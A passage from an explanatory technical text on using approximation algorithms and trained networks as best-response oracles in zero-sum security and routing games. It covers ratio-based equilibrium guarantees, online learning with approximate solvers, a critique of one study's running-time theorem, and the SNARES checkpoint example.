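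But we can calculate "98.9 per cent" only because we know the exact answer. In a large game, the lower bound rises and then levels off, and we can't tell whether it has reached the true value or every search is missing the same solutions.

A failed search for ways to exploit a program can be misleading, because the fault may lie in the search. Timbers and colleagues trained a chess program and then trained a network to exploit versions of it from different stages of training. The network succeeded against an early version but not against any version from 100,000 training batches onwards. The program was still far from perfect, since it couldn't beat the stronger levels of the chess program Stockfish. The researchers think their network failed because it never won a game at the start, and so had nothing to learn from.

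Letting the defending program search longer also helps, but not enough in Go. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the adversary's win rate fell from 97.3 to 72 per cent. That search takes over an hour per move, even on powerful home computers.

An incomplete search can be acceptable in practice, because the effort needed to find a weakness is useful information. Timbers and colleagues note that a chess player who loses only to one very clever line of play is better than one who always resigns, although both have the same exploitability. If we search for attacks with far more computing power than any real attacker has, and find none, we may reasonably feel safer.

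That argument depends on attackers having to find the weakness for themselves, but an attack that is hard to find can be easy to copy. In Go, one of the researchers, a strong player, learned the ring attack from the adversary's games and used it without a computer to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

The argument also doesn't apply to the defender's own oracle. When that oracle misses route AC, the attacker can benefit just by hitting A or C at random, and the defender sees no sign that a better patrol exists.

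## What does a guarantee stated as a ratio give?

The additive theorem assumes that the defender's oracle is always within a known ε₁ of the optimum. Most approximation algorithms instead guarantee at least a fraction α of the optimum. Their error can be as large as (1 − α) times the optimum, and running the outer algorithm for more rounds doesn't reduce it.

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, that error is at most 1 − α, so we could set ε₁ = 1 − α. For the greedy camera algorithm, which guarantees 63.2 per cent, ε₁ would be 0.368. In a game worth 0.3 to the defender, the additive theorem would guarantee only 0.3 − 0.368, which is negative and therefore useless. Using the ratio directly guarantees about 0.632 × 0.3, or 0.19.

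### What each player can secure

Suppose the attacker runs multiplicative weights on m targets, and an α-oracle returns the defender's route in each round. Against any attacker mixture, the best route earns at least v, so the returned route earns at least αv. The defender's average payoff F over the run is therefore at least αv.

After 4 ln m/ε² rounds, the attacker's average result is at most ε worse than that of the best single target. If the defender picks one of the returned routes at random, the expected payoff against any target is then at least F − ε, and so at least

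αv − ε

The attacker's final strategy is the average of the mixtures used during the run. In each round, no route could have earned more than 1/α times what the oracle's route earned, so no route earns more than F/α against the average mixture. F is at most v + ε, because the defender's random choice secures F − ε and no strategy secures more than v. The attacker therefore holds every route to at most

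(v + ε)/α

Suppose that the attacker's oracle is exact and that the double oracle algorithm's last small game has value u. The algorithm stops when the α-oracle's route earns no more than u against the attacker's mixture and no target holds the defender's mixture below u. The best route then earns at most u/α against the attacker's mixture. It also earns at least v, so u is at least αv, and the defender's mixture secures u. This time there is no ε to subtract, but the number of rounds has no useful bound.

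The result also bounds the value of the game, which lies between u and u/α once the algorithm stops at u. The exploitability is then at most u/α − u. If the attacker's oracle is also approximate, and may leave the defender with up to β times the lowest possible payoff, the defender's guarantee falls to αv/β.

The oracle that never returns route AC in the three-target game has a ratio of exactly 1/2. If the attacker hits A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, route AC earns a + c. The better of AB and BC earns b plus the larger of a and c, which is at least half as much. The theorem therefore guarantees the defender 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, while the additive theorem guarantees only 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. The algorithm stops at 1/2. That figure and α imply that v is between 1/2 and 1 and that the exploitability is at most 1/2. The true exploitability is 1/2.

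In general, αv is the best possible guarantee. Suppose there is one target and two routes, one that stops an attack with probability 1 and another that stops it with probability 1/2. A 1/2-oracle may return the worse route every time, so the defender gets half the value however many rounds are played.

Xu notes that if a solver can come within any chosen percentage of the defender's best response in polynomial time, we can use it to compute an ε-equilibrium. Xu leaves open whether a method for finding approximate equilibria would also give approximate best responses.

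### Games with a small value

The bound αv − ε is useful only if ε is much smaller than αv. Suppose the best strategy protects each of 1,000 targets with probability 0.02, so v is 0.02. An ε of 0.05, which takes 11,000 calls, then makes the bound negative, and it guarantees nothing. Reducing ε to a tenth of v, or 0.002, takes 6.9 million calls.

Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, prove a bound that is better for small values. In robust optimisation, a planner chooses a solution without knowing which of m objectives will apply, and wants to do well on the worst one. If the planner may randomise, this is a zero-sum game against an opponent who picks the objective. For payoffs between 0 and 1, their bound after T rounds has the form

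(1 − η)αv − ln m/(ηT)

where η is the step size of the multiplicative weights. With α = 0.632 and η = 0.08, about 87,000 calls are enough to lose no more than a tenth of v.

Some dependence on v is unavoidable. If each patrol covers only one of the 1,000 targets, v is 0.001, and any mixture of fewer than 1,000 patrols leaves at least one target unprotected and so guarantees nothing. Hellerstein and colleagues prove a similar result for games where every payoff is positive. To get within a small percentage of the value, a player may need a mixture whose size grows in proportion to the number of strategies.

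The problem is worse when objectives have very different scales. Suppose one objective has a maximum payoff of 1 and another has a maximum of 1,000. The value is at most 1, because the opponent can always choose the first, but an error of 1 per cent of the payoff range is 10. Kawase and Sumita (2018), in *Randomized Strategies for Robust Combinatorial Optimization*, address this by capping large payoffs. An opponent who wants to keep the payoff low will rarely choose an objective on which the planner could get a large one, so a high enough cap hardly changes the value. Their method guarantees a fraction α − ε of the value in polynomial time, provided that the α-oracle also works on the capped payoffs. The proved bound is still very large, at about 3 × 10¹¹ calls for 1,000 objectives, an α of 0.632 and an ε of 0.1.

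### Why payoffs can't be negative

An answer worth 5 when the optimum is 10 has a ratio of 50 per cent. If we subtract 9 from every payoff, the answer is worth −4 and the optimum 1, so the answer no longer reaches any positive fraction of the optimum. If we instead add 90 to every payoff, the answer is worth 95 and the optimum 100, so the ratio rises to 95 per cent although the answer is no better.

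Adding the same constant to every payoff in a game doesn't change anyone's best strategy or any additive error, but it does change what a ratio means. Pedramfar, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Tilted Convexity and an Exact Offline-Online Separation*, therefore treat the choice of zero as part of the problem. Subtracting c from every payoff increases the shortfall below α times the optimum by (1 − α)c. In the example, the shortfall rises from 0 to 4.5, which is half of 9.

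In security problems, the strength of a ratio guarantee depends on whether zero means no attacks stopped or no attacks succeeding. Suppose the best strategy stops 99 per cent of attacks and an algorithm guarantees 90 per cent of that, which is 89.1 per cent of attacks. The best strategy then lets 1 per cent of attacks succeed, while the algorithm may let 10.9 per cent succeed, almost eleven times as many.

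*Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (Wilder, 2017) uses nonnegative payoffs for a game where an attacker travels through a network to a target. The defender earns the target's value for stopping the attack and 0 otherwise. Unless all targets have the same value, this game differs from one where the defender loses the target's value when an attack succeeds. Suppose two targets are worth 10 and 1, and the defender protects each half the time. An attacker who wants to cause losses chooses the first, for an expected loss of 5 instead of 0.5. With Wilder's payoffs, the defender would earn 5 on average from attacks on the first target and 0.5 from attacks on the second, so an attacker minimising the defender's payoff chooses the second.

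We would have to add the same amount, 10, to every payoff to make the losses non-negative without changing the game. The defender would then get 9 even when an attack on the less valuable target succeeded, so a good ratio would be weaker evidence that the defender protects the targets well.

Multiplying payoffs is safer than adding to them. Hellerstein and colleagues show that multiplying all the payoffs for one of the opponent's strategies by a positive constant preserves the oracle's ratio, because it has the same effect on the oracle's problem as changing that strategy's probability. Their result covers, for example, games that score a search by its cost divided by the direct distance to the hiding place.

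### Mixtures of objectives

The oracle has to respond to mixtures of the opponent's strategies, so its ratio must hold for weighted averages of the objectives those strategies define, as well as for each objective separately.

For cameras, the greedy algorithm's ratio also holds against a mixture of objectives. Its proof requires that adding a camera never lowers the total and that returns diminish (submodularity). Against a mixture, the gain from a new camera is a weighted average of its gains under the separate objectives, so if each of those shrinks as we add other cameras, the average does too. Chen and colleagues use this fact to guarantee 1 − 1/e of the value, minus a term that approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. In the patrol game with a distance limit, a mixture changes only the weights of the sites, so the oracle always faces an orienteering problem.

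For tours, when the opponent chooses the table of travel times, whether the guarantee still holds depends on the algorithm. If going direct is never slower than a detour in any table, the same is true of the tables' average, so Christofides' algorithm still guarantees a ratio of 3/2. But the algorithms with better ratios for straight-line distances in the plane may no longer apply.

One map has North and East at the same point, and South and West together at another point 2 km away. A second map has North and West together, and East and South together 2 km away. Averaged over the two maps, neighbouring villages are 1 km apart and opposite villages are 2 km apart, as in the earlier example with eight houses. No single map can have these averages as its straight-line distances, because East and West would both have to be at the midpoint between North and South, yet 2 km apart.

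A ratio guarantee is harder to apply when the opponent can change the constraints. For example, when the opponent can close bridges, a route collects its prizes only if every bridge on it is open. Against a mixed strategy, the route's expected payoff is its total prize multiplied by the probability that all its bridges are open. An orienteering algorithm maximises a sum of prizes on a fixed network, so its ratio doesn't apply to maximising this product.

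Pedramfar and colleagues show how much harder it can be to optimise a mixture than a single objective. They study functions whose slope predicts changes in value to within a factor γ between 0 and 1. If the slope predicts a rise, the function must rise by at least γ times that amount, and if it predicts a fall, the function may fall by at most 1/γ times that amount. At γ = 1 these are the convex functions. For any smaller γ, we can still minimise each smooth function to any desired accuracy, but an average of several can encode a label cover problem. An oracle that guaranteed a ratio above γ for mixtures would therefore solve an NP-complete problem.

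Kawase and Sumita's caps must also keep the problem within the class the oracle can handle. A submodular payoff that is monotone, meaning it never falls as items are added, stays submodular and monotone when capped. A payoff that sums the items' values would no longer be a sum if the total were capped, so in that case they cap each item's value instead.

### Results for robust and submodular games

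All these guarantees are for mixed strategies. A fixed choice can secure much less, as in the patrol game, and a good fixed choice can be much harder to compute than a good mixed strategy. Chen and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find a single set of k items that secures 1 − 1/e of the best worst-case payoff, even when each objective is a sum of item values.

Combining all the sets in the mixture gives a single set, but it can contain far more than k items. For 10 cameras, 100 objectives, a value of 0.5 and an error of 0.1, the bound on its size is about 9,200 cameras.

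They also apply the method to neural networks that must recognise characters under several kinds of image corruption, using ordinary training as the oracle. The resulting mixture did better on the worst corruption than networks trained for average performance. However, the theorem applies only if training has a ratio α, which they assume because nobody has proved it.

Multiplicative weights is impractical in Wilder's network game, where the defender puts checkpoints on k links, because the attacker can take any of exponentially many paths. Finding the attacker's best path against an arbitrary mixed strategy of the defender is NP-hard. It is easy if each link e independently has a checkpoint with probability xₑ. The probability of getting through is then the product of (1 − xₑ) over the links in the path. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so a shortest-path algorithm can find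 the best path.

However, making the choices independently can lower the defender's payoff. On a path with two links, a defender who always guards exactly one link stops every attack, but a defender who guards each link independently with probability 1/2 lets the attacker through a quarter of the time. Wilder uses a known result that replacing a mixture with independent choices of the same probabilities keeps at least 1 − 1/e of the payoff. Optimising the probabilities introduces another factor of 1 − 1/e, so the final guarantee is (1 − 1/e)², or about 40 per cent, of the value, minus ε. A stronger oracle for the attacker, which can respond to mixtures of several independent distributions, removes one of the two factors.

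*An O(log log n)-approximate budget feasible mechanism for subadditive valuations* (2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for another game with exponentially many strategies, a bidding game over n items. The algorithm finds a mixed strategy for one player whose payoff is within a factor of O(log log n) of the best possible.

| Problem for the player with the guarantee | Guarantee | Source |
|---|---|---|
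| Choose k items; submodular payoffs that never fall as items are added; short list of objectives | 1 − 1/e, minus a vanishing term | Chen and colleagues |
| The same payoffs, with a budget for the items' total cost | 1 − 1/e − ε | Kawase and Sumita |
| Submodular payoffs that may fall as items are added; any set allowed | 1/2 − ε | Kawase and Sumita |
| Payoffs that add up item values, with a budget for total cost | 1 − ε | Kawase and Sumita |
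| Choose k items; submodular payoffs that never fall; exponentially many objectives | (1 − 1/e)² − ε | Wilder |
| The same, with the stronger oracle for the opponent | 1 − 1/e − ε | Wilder |
| Search boxes for a hidden object when some must be opened before others | At most twice the optimal expected cost | Hellerstein and colleagues |

### When the player with the oracle must choose first

In the derivations above, the defender sees the attacker's current mixture before calling the oracle. When the opponent's next mixture isn't available in advance, a player can learn only from earlier rounds. This problem is called online learning. A delivery company faces it when it has to choose today's tour before it knows the traffic.

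With an exact solver, the company can add random noise to the past travel times and choose the tour with the lowest total. Over time, its average travel time approaches that of the best fixed tour. *Playing Games with Approximation Algorithms* (Kakade, Kalai and Ligett, 2007) shows that this method can fail if the company simply replaces the exact solver with an approximation algorithm.

Suppose there are ten tours. For the first 100 days, each costs 1 a day. For the next 100 days, only tour 1 costs 1 a day and the others are free, then only tour 2 costs 1, and so on until day 1,100. Each tour costs 200 in total. While tour 1 is the only one that isn't free, its past total is between 100 and 199, and the lowest past total is 100. A solver with a ratio of 2 may therefore return tour 1 throughout this period, and may do the same with each of the other tours in turn. The company then pays 1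 every day, or 1,100 in total, 5.5 times the cost of any fixed tour. If the periods are long enough, the random noise is too small to prevent this.

The widely used greedy algorithm can fail in the same way. Kakade and colleagues construct a sequence of problems where the task is to hire contractors to cover a set of jobs at the lowest cost. If we run the algorithm on past costs, we pay at least 0.1 per round on average, while the best fixed choice costs 4/n, where n is the number of available contractors. The ratio between the two grows in proportion to n, but the algorithm's guaranteed ratio grows only like log n.

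Their algorithm has low α-regret, which is the average cost minus α times the average cost of the best fixed choice. It keeps a list of numbers that describes an average tour, such as how often the tour uses each road. After each day, it adjusts the list to use expensive roads less. It then calls the solver repeatedly to build a random choice among real tours whose expected cost is no higher than the list's. Over T days, the bound on α-regret shrinks like 1/√T.

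The adjustment can produce negative road costs, which many approximation algorithms can't handle. The method replaces the costs with the nearest ones the solver accepts, usually by setting negative costs to zero, and then corrects the list for the difference. *Online Improper Learning with an Approximation Oracle* (2018) also assumes non-negative costs when it treats this problem as a special case of a more general one.

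Kakade and colleagues' method may need up to 4(α + 2)²T calls a day. For a ratio α of 3/2 and T = 1,000 days, that is 49,000 calls a day. Garber's *Efficient Online Linear Optimization with Approximation Algorithms* (2017) reduces the daily average to order log T, but the α-regret then shrinks only as 1/T^(1/3).

Some approximation algorithms work without this repair. Goemans and Williamson's guarantee for Max-Cut holds for each link separately, so it doesn't depend on errors on different links cancelling out. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Monotone Stochastic Optimization under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2026) requires a compatibility condition for a different online method. The condition ensures that a choice the oracle makes using estimated inputs is also good for the true inputs. A ratio for the estimated inputs alone doesn't guarantee this.

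We compare the company with α times the best cost because approaching the best cost itself can be computationally hard. If an efficient online method could approach the best fixed choice, we could give it the same hard instance every day until one of its answers was nearly optimal. *Bandits with Single-Peaked Preferences and Limited Resources* (2025) uses this argument for a problem where no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum, unless P = NP.

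Even a solver that optimises each day's objective exactly may not be enough to match the payoff of the best fixed choice. For the functions that Pedramfar and colleagues study, a polynomial-time online method can guarantee a fraction γ of that payoff, up to a term whose daily average tends to zero. No such method can guarantee a larger fraction unless NP = RP, meaning that randomised polynomial-time algorithms could solve every problem in NP.

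## Why did one study prove its bound with approximation algorithms and run its experiments with reinforcement learning?

Li and colleagues study zero-sum games in which one player picks a route and the other sets continuous quantities, such as how much each customer orders. They prove a bound on the time needed to solve such a game by assuming that an approximation algorithm finds the routes, but in their experiments a trained network finds them.

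They used an approximation algorithm in the proof because they believed that only approximation algorithms come with complexity analysis and performance guarantees. They used reinforcement learning in the experiments because finding the best route is NP-hard in most of these games, and trained networks have become good at similar problems. Both reasons are sensible, but as a result the theorem applies to a different algorithm from the one tested in the experiments.

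### Routes against continuous parameters

The route player has finitely many choices, though far too many to list. The opponent has infinitely many, such as every possible setting of nine numbers between 0 and 1. The opponent needn't be a person. It can stand for the weather, or anything else a planner is unsure about, and the equilibrium is then a plan that holds up in the worst case. Li and colleagues test three games:

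| Game | The route player | The opponent influences | Payoff depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering salesman | Visits some cities so that every other city is close enough to a visited one | How close is close enough | Length of the tour |
| Vehicle routing | Serves every customer with a van of limited capacity | The customers' demands | Length of the route |
| Patrolling | Picks a patrol within a limit | The probability of an attack on each target | Value of the targets protected |

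They prove that such a game always has an equilibrium if the opponent's set of choices is closed and bounded and the payoff changes continuously with the choice. To see why, we can restrict the opponent to a fine grid of choices. The game is then finite, so it has an equilibrium. Every choice off the grid has almost the same payoff as a nearby grid point, so the opponent gains almost nothing by leaving the grid. As we refine the grid, this gain shrinks to 0, and some sequence of grid equilibria converges to an equilibrium of the full game.

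Continuity can fail in the two delivery games. Suppose a van carries 10 units and its three customers order 4, 3 and 3. If the last order rises to 3.01, the van has to return to the depot to reload, which adds several kilometres to the route. A city just outside the covering distance can likewise force an extra stop. The theorem therefore requires some randomness in the demands or distances to smooth out these jumps. With noise in the last order, a small change in the opponent's numbers changes only the probability of the extra trip, so the expected length changes gradually.

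### The running-time theorem

Theorem 4, at the end of an appendix, bounds the total running time by

O(p(f + Td³))

Here f is the time the approximation algorithm takes to find one route. Li and colleagues don't name the algorithm, so f could be anything from n² to n¹⁰⁰.

The term Td³ is the time a bandit method takes to find the opponent's reply, where T is the number of trials and d is the number of parameters. In each trial, the method picks a setting, observes the payoff, and uses the result to choose the next setting. The d³ is presumably the time needed to invert a d × d matrix, which bandit methods for linear payoffs do after each trial. With nine parameters and 10,000 trials, Td³ is about 7 million operations, which take less than a hundredth of a second at a billion operations per second.

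The error of the reply depends on T, though, so T can't be chosen freely. When the payoff is linear in the d parameters, standard bandit methods have an average error of roughly d/√T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an error of 0.05 with nine parameters therefore takes about 32,000 trials. The payoff is linear in the patrol game, but in the other two games the opponent's numbers change distances or demands that determine whether a route is complete, so a bound for linear payoffs wouldn't apply.

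The remaining factor, p, is never defined but appears to be the number of rounds of the double oracle algorithm. The convergence proof shows only that the number of rounds is finite, and no polynomial bound on p is given. Without one, the formula gives the time per round but not the time to solve a game.

The formula also leaves out the time needed to solve the small game in each round. After 500 rounds that each add one strategy per player, that game has 250,000 payoffs to calculate and a linear program of the same size to solve. The time this takes per round grows with p, so the total time grows faster than linearly in p.

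The formula does not depend on the quality of the routes, so it would also hold for the nearest-site rule or for a network whose training stops after a fixed number of updates. Complexity analysis is therefore not limited to approximation algorithms. The other methods lack a useful bound on quality, which matters for the equilibrium but not for Theorem 4.

In their conference slides, Li and colleagues present results on the existence of an equilibrium and on the algorithm's convergence with exact and with approximate replies. They leave out Theorem 4, so it would be unfair to treat it as the paper's main claim.

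### What they ran

The tested system replaces both of the theorem's subroutines with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. An attention network trained with REINFORCE builds the routes, and a network trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation) produces the opponent's numbers. PPO makes choices that earn high rewards more likely, but limits how much each update can change the network's behaviour.

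As in PSRO, the program trains a new network for each player in every round and adds both networks to the small game. Each oracle call is therefore a whole training run, which takes far longer than generating a route with a trained network. But the resulting strategy can build routes on many maps, whereas an approximation algorithm would return one route for one map.

The measured exploitability was:

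| Game | 20 nodes | 50 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Covering salesman | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Vehicle routing | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Patrolling | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The rows aren't comparable, because tour lengths and protected values have different scales. Going from 20 to 50 nodes hardly changes the figure for the covering salesman, but nearly triples it for vehicle routing and more than quadruples it for patrolling. All six figures are lower bounds, because the trained networks can miss better replies. The true increase may be larger if the networks also get worse at finding replies on bigger maps.

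For the patrol game with 20 nodes, an exact check would have taken little computation. We can compute the shortest path from the start that visits each set of targets and ends at each possible last stop. The resulting table has about 5 million entries and doesn't depend on the attacker. To find the best reply to any attacker mixture, we then search the roughly 524,000 sets of targets for the one with the most weight among those that fit within the limit. This would show how much of the true exploitability the trained patrols had missed. With 50 nodes, the table would need more than 10¹⁶ entries, so an exact check would need a more efficient solver.

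Li and colleagues also compared their route player with heuristics and with networks trained in other ways, using two kinds of opponent, one produced by their own algorithm and one that sets its numbers at random. They report that in all three games their player earned a better average reward on the training maps and generalised better to new maps. This is good evidence that training against a mixture of opponents makes a network more robust. It is weaker evidence about equilibrium, because a new opponent trained to exploit the final route player could reduce its reward more than either kind of test opponent did.

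Reinforcement learning wasn't the only practical option. *Contested Route Planning* uses specialised routing algorithms as oracles to solve a related game, in which an adversary tries to disrupt a vehicle en route. Its double oracle runs take seconds on realistic road networks. But someone has to find a suitable routing algorithm for each new game, while the same kind of neural network can learn all three of the games above.

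### An approximation algorithm for the patrol game

Theorem 4 could have specified an algorithm for patrolling, where finding the defender's best response always means solving an orienteering problem with a prize at each target.

Chekuri, Korula and Pál gave an algorithm for orienteering that collects at least 1/(2 + ε) of the optimum, for any ε above 0. The previous best guarantee was a third. Their algorithm lets the start and end points differ but doesn't require it, so it also covers patrols that have to return to base. Rohwedder's *Approximating Submodular Orienteering via Rooted Subgraph Decomposition* (November 2026) still gave this as the guarantee for networks where every road can be used in both directions.

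The algorithm maximises the number of places visited, but targets in the patrol game have different prizes. We can represent a larger prize by putting more copies of the target in the same place. If we remove the targets that are out of reach, then round every remaining prize down to a multiple of 1/5,000 of the largest, a map with 50 targets needs at most 250,000 copies. The rounding loses at most 1 per cent of the largest prize in total, and so at most 1 per cent of the optimum.

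One-way streets make the problem much harder. For directed networks, Chekuri and colleagues guarantee only a patrol that visits at least OPT/O(log² OPT) targets, where OPT is the number the best patrol visits. If OPT is 20, (log₂ 20)² is about 19, so the guarantee might amount to a single target, even ignoring the constant hidden by the O notation. Later work has improved the bound, but Rohwedder notes that nobody knows whether any constant ratio is possible.

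For targets in the plane, polynomial-time algorithms can come within any chosen fraction δ of the optimum, but they can be very slow. One has a running time of at least n^(c/δ), where n is the number of targets and c is a constant. With 50 targets, δ = 0.05 and c = 1, that would be 50²⁰, or about 10³⁴, operations.

Some algorithms with a proved ratio are practical. For example, *Combinatorial Algorithms for Rooted Prize-Collecting Walks* (2021) includes tests of its orienteering algorithms on patrols with a fixed start, a fixed start and end, or a return to the start. For each map, the tests give the prize collected and an upper bound on the optimum. An experiment could therefore have compared the trained network with the kind of algorithm that Theorem 4 assumes.

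### When the opponent changes the demands

In the vehicle routing game, a route that needs one reload at low demand may need three at high demand, so the oracle has to plan for several sets of constraints at once. Researchers have studied this problem separately as the vehicle routing problem with stochastic demands. As *Approximation Algorithms for Vehicle Routing Problems with Stochastic Demands on Trees* (2013) defines it, the van learns a customer's demand only on arrival, and the aim is to minimise the expected length of the route. For networks without loops, that paper gives algorithms that produce routes with an expected length of at most 2 times the optimum if a delivery can be split over several visits, and at most 3 times if it can't.

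For deliveries that can't be split, *Approximation Algorithms for the Cumulative Vehicle Routing Problem with Stochastic Demands* (2025) gives an approximation ratio of 1.75 plus the ratio of the travelling salesman algorithm it uses, or 3.25 with Christofides' algorithm. *Tight Approximations for Fixed-Order Vehicle Routing with Stochastic Demands* (October 2026) lowered this ratio to 3, and the ratio for deliveries that can be split to 2.

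The newest result is especially useful for games because its proof covers every possible list of demands. The algorithm fixes an order of customers and draws a random number before the van sets out. The expected length of the route is then at most 3 times the shortest possible for whichever list of demands occurs. Many results on random demands concern only the average over a known distribution, but this one doesn't require the planner to know the distribution.

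The algorithm gives a guarantee for the whole game without using double oracle. For each list of demands the opponent could choose, take the length of the shortest route for a planner who knows that list in advance, and let M be the greatest of these lengths. If the opponent always chooses the list that gives M, every route is at least M long, so the value of the game, measured as a length, is at least M. The algorithm's random route has an expected length of at most 3M whatever the opponent does, which is at most 3 times the value. This guarantee needs no rounds and no bandit method, but it does require that the van visit every customer and that detours are never shorter than direct trips.

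The algorithm takes roughly n⁷ operations to put n customers in order. At a billion operations a second, and ignoring the constant, that takes about a second for 20 customers and 13 minutes for 50. But a factor of 3 is a weak guarantee for a delivery company. A neural network may do much better, as the best one did in the tests with known demands, though nobody has proved that it will.

This result came out after the paper by Li and colleagues, so they couldn't have cited it. But algorithms of this general kind are older, and *Tight Approximations for Fixed-Order Vehicle Routing with Stochastic Demands* credits a 2012 paper by Gupta and colleagues with observing that such algorithms don't need the distribution as input.

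### When the opponent changes the covering distances

The covering salesman is the least promising of the three games for an approximation algorithm. Even when the covering distances are known, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant approximation ratio for general metric distances, unless P = NP.

We can prove this with the dominating set problem, which asks for the fewest nodes such that every other node is linked to one of them. We treat each node as a city, set the distance between linked cities to 1 and between all other pairs to 2, and let a city cover everything within distance 1. A tour then covers every city exactly when its stops form a dominating set, and a tour with k stops has a length between k and 2k. If an algorithm's tour were always at most c times as long as the best one, its stops would form a dominating set at most 2c times as large as the smallest. If P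 ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant ratio for dominating set, so none can for these tours. The argument doesn't rule out a constant ratio for cities in the plane.

A weaker guarantee may still be possible. Suppose the salesman commits to an order of cities and drives home as soon as every city is covered. If the opponent mixes several settings of the covering distances, the stop where he turns home depends on the setting, and the best reply is the order with the lowest expected length. This is close to the problem in *Minimum Latency Submodular Cover* (2011), which is to find a path that minimises the sum of the distances driven before each of several measures of coverage is complete. Here each setting's measure is the fraction of cities covered so far, repeated in proportion to the setting's probability. Leaving out the drive home at most doubles the approximation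 ratio, because the drive home is never longer than the drive out.

The algorithm repeatedly looks for a short path that covers as much as possible. It can use a polynomial-time routine that finds a constant fraction of the best possible coverage, but the path may be longer than allowed by a factor that grows slightly faster than log² n. For 50 cities, (log₂ 50)² is already about 32, and almost any tour a person drew by hand would be less than 32 times as long as necessary.

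Patrolling would have the same difficulty if a car protected every target within sight of its route. Two stops could then protect the same target, so the total prize would no longer be the sum of the prizes at each stop. Rohwedder studies this problem, orienteering with diminishing returns, and cites a proof that no constant ratio is possible in polynomial time unless P = NP. His algorithm has the best known polynomial-time guarantee, a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n but faster than any fixed power of log n.

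### A ratio where the equilibrium bound needs an additive error

Even in the patrol game, an approximation algorithm is hard to combine with the paper's theorem on approximate replies, which requires a small additive error, ε₁. If an algorithm guarantees only half of the optimum, ε₁ can be as large as half the best patrol's payoff. That guarantee would keep ε₁ within 0.03, the exploitability measured at 20 nodes, only if the best patrol's payoff were at most 0.06.

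There are two ways to get a small additive error in polynomial time. For targets in the plane, we can choose δ so that δ times the largest possible payoff is small, but the running time is then very long. Alternatively, if the defender can run patrols longer than the limit, they can use the algorithm from *Algorithms and Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic k-TSP*, whose additive error can be as small as one over any chosen power of n, and secure almost the value of the original game.

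It makes more sense to keep the ratio and change the outer algorithm. The payoff in the patrol game is linear in the attacker's nine numbers, so the attacker always has a best reply in which each number is 0 or 1. There are only 2⁹ = 512 such replies, so the attacker can use multiplicative weights. With m choices, payoffs between 0 and 1, and an ε of 0.05, the formula 4 ln m/ε² gives about 10,000 calls to the orienteering algorithm. With d parameters, ln m is ln 2ᵈ, or about 0.69d, so the number of calls grows only in proportion to d. The payoff is also a sum with one term for each number, so the program can update nine separate pairs of weights instead of listing all 512 choices.

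This would replace the unbounded p in Theorem 4 with 10,000 and the bandit method with a simple update. The defender would be guaranteed slightly less than half the value of the game, minus 0.05. A trained network might secure 95 per cent of the value on the same map, but only the algorithm that Li and colleagues assumed, and didn't run, would give a guarantee that holds for every map.

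## How can a fast solver be used without giving up the guarantee?

A defender can run both the trained network and the approximation algorithm on the same map, and some ways of combining them preserve the algorithm's proven guarantee. Other approaches leave most of the work to the fast solver and use a slower method to check its output, or build a bound into the network itself.

### Keep the better of two answers

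A program can run both an approximation algorithm and a network, then keep the better route. Suppose the best possible route is worth OPT, the algorithm's route is worth A, and the network's route is worth N. If A ≥ α × OPT, then max(A, N) ≥ A ≥ α × OPT, however bad the network is. To compare the routes, the program only has to check that the network's route is feasible and add up the weights it covers. The running time is the sum of the two solvers' times. The approximation algorithm's ratio holds for every mixture the attacker can produce, so the combined solver's ratio does too.

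In a game, this preserves the defender's guarantee of αv − ε. But the final strategy may be worse than the one the approximation algorithm would have produced alone, because a different reply changes the attacker's mixtures in later rounds. If the attacker has a short list of targets, we can run the game with and without the fast solver, calculate each final strategy's worst-case payoff, and keep the better strategy.

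Another option is to start a heuristic from the approximation algorithm's answer, as when 2-opt starts from a nearest insertion tour. *The Exact Approximation Ratio of k-means++* (Reddy, 2026) studies a widely used example. The k-means problem is to place k centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from a set of points to their nearest centres. Lloyd's algorithm, the usual heuristic, can stop far from the optimum, but it never increases this sum. k-means++ chooses the starting centres at random, favouring points far from the centres already chosen. With ten centres, the expected sum at the start is at most 7.897 times the optimum, and this bound still holds after any number of Lloyd's steps.

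Keeping the better of two answers can also improve a proved ratio if both methods have bounds and their worst cases differ. *Improved approximation algorithms for capacitated cluster editing* (2026) does this for a problem about dividing a network into groups of limited size, where a lower objective value is better. One method's answer has a value of at most 2L − D on average, and the other's at most 3.06 × D + OPT. Here OPT is the optimal value, L is essentially at most OPT, and D varies between instances. The better answer's value is no more than any weighted average of the two. Giving the first a weight of 153/203 and the second 50/203 cancels D and leaves a ratio of about 1.75, whereas the first method alone guarantees only 2. A trained neural network has no proved bound of this kind, so it cannot improve the ratio in this way.

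### Call the exact solver only when the fast one fails

The double oracle algorithm needs best responses only to prove that it can stop. Until then, any response that improves on the current strategies is enough.

*A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) studies a game based on police checkpoints in Mumbai. The attacker drives from a starting point, such as a landing place on the coast, to one of several targets. The defender places a few checkpoints on streets and loses the target's value if the attacker's path avoids them all. Finding a best response is NP-hard for both players. The paper's algorithm, RUGGED, uses exact solvers for both. On a map of southern Mumbai with 252 junctions and four checkpoints, it took nine and a half hours.

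*Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks* (Jain, Conitzer and Tambe, 2013) introduced SNARES, which adds a heuristic for each player. The defender's heuristic places checkpoints greedily, like the camera algorithm, and the attacker's is a modified shortest-path search. SNARES adds a heuristic reply to the small game if it improves the player's payoff by more than 0.001, and otherwise calls the exact solver.

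On random maps with 50 junctions, the heuristics reduced the average time from 330 seconds to 4.5. SNARES needed the exact solver in only 1.7 per cent of rounds for the defender and 15.8 per cent for the attacker. It also has a better starting point, which it gets by first solving an easier game with only the most valuable target. With both changes, the times in seconds for four checkpoints on the Mumbai maps were:

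| Junctions | RUGGED | SNARES |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 33 | 8 |
| 129 | 3,140 | 21 |
| 252 | 34,345 | 31 |

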